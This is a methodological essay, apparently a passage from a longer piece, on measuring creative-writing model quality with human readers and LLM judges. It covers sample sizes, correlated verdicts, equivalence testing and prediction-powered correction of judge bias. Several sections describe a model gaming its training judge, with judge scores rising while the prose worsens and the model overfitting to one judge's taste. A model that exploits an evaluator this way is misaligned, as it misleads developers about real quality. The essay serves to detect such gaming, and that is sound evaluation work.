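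Length is harder to control for, because if training made the stories longer, readers may prefer them for their length rather than their prose. Cutting the longer story would ruin its ending, so the usual remedy is to compare only stories of similar length. But keeping to the requested length is also a skill, and the evaluation should credit a model for learning it. A team can therefore report the win rate over all pairs to show which model serves users better, along with the win rate over pairs of similar length, which is closer to a test of the prose.

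The team should also report who the readers were and how it chose them. Rajendhran and colleagues recruited four people and kept two after a practice round. Screening out careless readers is sensible, but a team that drops people whose taste differs from its own can produce the result it wants. A safer screen would use questions with clear answers, such as which character left the room.

The team also needs to fix its rule for ties beforehand, because dropping ties can inflate a modest win rate. Ties are common when comparisons are derived from ratings, since a reader may give two stories a 4 but readily choose one if asked. The team should fix the number of comparisons too. If it checks the results every few days and stops once the difference looks significant, it will report false gains far more often than the nominal 5%.

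### Testing more than the last checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one point in training. A test of only the final checkpoint can't show whether the writing got worse partway through. Suppose readers prefer the final checkpoint to the starting model 60% of the time. They might have liked each checkpoint better than the one before, or they might have preferred a checkpoint from halfway through to the starting model 68% of the time. In the second case, the writing got worse after that checkpoint while the judge's score kept rising, and the developer should have stopped earlier.

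The most efficient way to detect such a decline is to have readers compare the middle checkpoint directly with the last one. If preferences follow the Elo formula, a model with a 68% win rate over the starting model should beat one with 60% in about 59% of comparisons. Detecting that preference takes about 260 comparisons. It would take about 1,100 to measure each checkpoint against the starting model in separate samples and then test whether 68% differs from 60%.

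### How many comparisons are enough?

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real preference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a true win rate p, the number of independent comparisons needed is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The denominator has the largest effect, because halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The table adds reading time and cost at the rates in the POLARIS study, where two readers earned $650 for rating 60 texts each and took about 13 minutes per text. Each comparison requires reading two texts.

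| True win rate | Comparisons | Reading time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 21 hours | $510 |
| 67.5% | 62 | 27 hours | $670 |
| 60% | 194 | 85 hours | $2,100 |
| 55% | 783 | 343 hours | $8,500 |

A proper test for a 60% win rate would therefore have cost about four times as much as the POLARIS training run. That cost probably explains why so many writing projects rely on language-model judges for most of their evidence.

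A test with 40 comparisons would detect a true 60% win rate only about one time in four. Without ties, the observed win rate has to reach about 66% to count as significant, so any test of this size that detects a true 60% win rate also overestimates it. The readers' 67.5% preference for POLARIS-9B over the original model may be somewhat too high for this reason.

Letting readers declare a tie removes some noise if those who see no difference would otherwise choose at random. If a third of comparisons are tied, detecting a win rate that would be 60% with forced choices takes about 130 comparisons instead of 194. But if readers who declare ties have a weak preference, allowing ties loses that information.

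Tests that cover many models need many comparisons. Surge AI collected more than 5,000 comparisons for a leaderboard with at least ten models. Spread evenly over ten models, 5,000 comparisons give about 110 per pair, which is enough to detect a win rate of 63% but not 55%. Estimating all the ratings together helps somewhat, because a result against one model also provides information about the others.

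### Why 40 verdicts can be worth fewer than 40

The formula assumes independent comparisons. Two readers who judge the same pair of stories don't provide two independent pieces of evidence about the models, because both verdicts depend on whether one model happened to write a good story for that prompt. If each pair gets m verdicts and the correlation between them is ρ, then

effective number = total verdicts / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

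In the author-imitation study, kappa for judgments of the prompted AI texts' quality was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among lay readers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Using kappa as a rough value for ρ, three expert verdicts on one pair are worth about 1.6 independent verdicts, and 20 lay verdicts are worth about 8. Extra readings of the same pair therefore add more when readers disagree, but even 20 lay readings of one pair are worth less than eight or nine new pairs.

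Verdicts by the same reader are also correlated. For example, a reader who dislikes jargon will mark down a jargon-heavy model on every prompt. In POLARIS, each of the two readers contributed 20 comparisons per pair of models. If the correlation between a reader's own verdicts were only 0.1, the 40 comparisons would provide about as much information as 14 independent ones.

To account for repeated prompts, Rajendhran and colleagues resampled the 20 prompts many times and recalculated the win rate. Their three intervals extend 10 to 14 points either side of the win rate, compared with 12 or 13 for 40 independent comparisons with the same numbers of ties, so repeating prompts seems to have reduced precision only slightly. The intervals don't account for differences between readers, which no calculation can estimate reliably from two people. Chakrabarty and colleagues grouped verdicts by reader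 when calculating margins of error, which works much better with 516 lay readers than with two.

For a fixed budget, the best plan is usually to use many prompts and many readers, with only a few readings of each pair. Some pairs still need two or more readers so that the team can measure agreement.

### "No difference found" is not "shown to be equal"

A small test often finds no significant difference between two models that do differ. To show that two models are about equal, a team has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method requires the 90% confidence interval for the win rate to lie entirely within the chosen margin around 50%.

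With a margin of 45% to 55%, this takes about 860 independent comparisons if the models really are equal. With a margin of 40% to 60%, it takes about 210.

POLARIS-9B's win rate against Qwen3.5-27B was 51.2%, and the published interval converts to a 90% interval of roughly 43% to 60%. If the team had chosen the wider margin in advance, the models would barely have passed as equal, ignoring the uncertainty from having only two readers. With the narrower margin, they would clearly have failed. The data therefore support the POLARIS paper's phrase "statistically indistinguishable" much better than its claim of parity.

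### How closely can any judge match noisy readers?

Rajendhran and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.538 and a weighted kappa of 0.364 for the two readers' overall ratings. These statistics measure different things, so they don't conflict.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts, as opposed to differences between readers and chance. The version in the paper applies to the average of two readers' ratings. A standard conversion gives the value for one reader:

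0.538 / (2 − 0.538) = 0.37

Weighted kappa compares the readers' disagreements with those expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so one between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 3 and 4. It describes single ratings, which is why 0.364 is so close to 0.37. By either measure, a little over a third of the variation in one reader's ratings reflects differences between the texts that the other reader also noticed.

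This limits how closely any judge can match readers' ratings. A judge whose scores exactly matched the average opinion of such readers would correlate at only √0.37, or 0.61, with one reader's ratings and at √0.538, or 0.73, with the average of two readers. If ratings are normally distributed, that judge would agree with one reader on about 71% of pairs, while two readers would agree with each other on about 62%.

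A judge that agrees with readers as often as they agree with each other therefore may not have reached the limit. A low correlation also doesn't always mean that a judge is poor. For example, if a judge has a correlation of 0.40 with one reader's ratings and the maximum is 0.61, dividing 0.40 by 0.61 suggests a correlation of about 0.66 with readers' shared opinion.

More readers per text raise the limit. At this level of agreement, the average of four readers would have an intraclass correlation of 0.70, and it would take seven to reach 0.80. Adding readers makes sense for checking whether a judge ranks individual stories correctly, but a team that only wants the win rate between two models gets more from new prompts.

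### Correcting many judge scores with a few readings

Judges are cheap and biased, while readers are expensive and define the quantity of interest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a way to combine the two. A judge scores a large collection of texts, people read a random sample of them, and the sample shows how far off the judge is:

corrected average = judge's average on all texts + average of (human − judge) on the sample

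Suppose a judge prefers the new model in 72% of 5,000 pairs. Readers see 200 of those pairs and prefer the new model in 54%, while the judge prefers it in 70% of the same 200. The readers' rate is 16 points lower, so the corrected win rate is 72% − 16 points = 56%. This removes the judge's bias even if its cause is unknown.

The precision of the result depends on how often the judge and readers agree on individual pairs. If a win for the new model counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each model wins half the time, the variance of one human verdict is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the judge agrees with readers on 73% of pairs and errs equally in both directions, the difference between the human and judge verdicts is 0 in 73% of pairs and +1 or −1 in the other 27%, so its variance is 0.27. The exact formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same value when the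 judge has scored a very large number of pairs.

Adding thousands of judge verdicts makes the corrected figure slightly less precise than the readers' own average, since 0.27 is larger than 0.25.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = readers' average + λ × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. For balanced votes, the best λ equals the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the readers'. At 73% agreement, that correlation is 2 × 0.73 − 1, or 0.46. The variance then falls to 0.25 × (1 − 0.46²), or 0.197, 21% below that of the readings alone.

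| Agreement on pairs | Readers alone | Plain correction | Best weight | Variance cut by best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53.9% | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.249 | under 1% |
| 73% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.197 | 21% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 64% |

If the judge agrees with human readers 73% of the time, combining its verdicts with 100 human readings gives about as precise an estimate as 127 human readings alone. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gain, about 50%, in estimating the accuracy of image-recognition models. At 53.9% agreement, the average for prompted judges on AI-written pairs, the judge adds almost no precision.

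Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a rule for planning a study. If a test would need n human readings without a judge, adding judge scores, however many, can't reduce that number below n × (1 − correlation²). For the 194 comparisons needed to detect a 60% win rate, a judge with 73% agreement lowers the minimum to about 153, a useful reduction that leaves most of the reading to people.

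Most of the benefit comes from a fairly small number of judge labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested the method on search results with 30 human labels and found that it stopped improving at about 100 judge labels per human label. The correction lowered the standard error by 21%, from 4.45 to 3.50, which corresponds to a 38% reduction in variance.

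Kim also recommends collecting more human readings where the judge is less reliable. In one example, with 500 texts of each of two kinds, the judge explains 80% of the variation in human ratings for one kind and 30% for the other. The most efficient plan has people read 33 texts of the first kind and 61 of the second. For fiction, this might mean having people read more of the long stories, if a pilot study shows that the judge does worse on them. Dividing the readings this way saves at most about 13% over an even split in Kim's calculations.

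The method fails if the readings aren't a random sample of the texts the judge scored. A team that gives readers only the most interesting stories, or only the pairs the judge was most confident about, will measure the wrong bias. Leaderboards that choose each new comparison based on earlier results need special versions of the method, because most existing versions assume a fixed sampling plan, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

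A judge's bias can grow during training, so each checkpoint needs its own readings by blinded humans. For example, a judge that overrates metaphor may score an early checkpoint 5 points too high and a late one 20 points too high, because the late one uses more metaphors. A correction measured on the early checkpoint would miss most of the later bias. Readings at each checkpoint also show whether the bias is growing.

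### Can a second judge replace the readers?

Using a language-model judge from another company is much cheaper than hiring readers. Rajendhran and colleagues' check with Claude Sonnet 5 covered five models in 5,760 comparisons, and the Elo ratings from Claude's judgments correlated at 0.99 with those from Gemini 3 Flash's.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, even of agreement between the judges. The five models ranged from GPT-5.4 to the untrained 9B model, and if two judges agree on the best and worst models, their ratings will correlate highly almost regardless of how they order the rest. If Claude had rated POLARIS-9B exactly level with Qwen3.5-27B, roughly as the human readers did, its ratings would still have had a correlation of 0.96 with Gemini's.

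The larger problem is that a bias shared by the judges also raises the correlation between their scores. In a hypothetical example, 40% of the variation in each judge's scores comes from quality as readers see it, 55% from a liking for polished prose that both judges share, and 5% from each judge's own quirks. If these three parts are unrelated, the judges' scores have a correlation of 0.95 with each other but only √0.40, or 0.63, with quality as readers see it. Adding a third judge with the same taste would make the result look more reliable without reducing the shared bias.

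A second judge is still worth using because it can reveal a failure before the team pays any readers. If a model's gain shrinks sharply when another company's judge scores its writing, the model has probably overfit to the first judge, and the team can go back to an earlier checkpoint. The second judge's scores can also be added to the weighted correction, but they improve its precision only to the extent that they help predict readers' choices.
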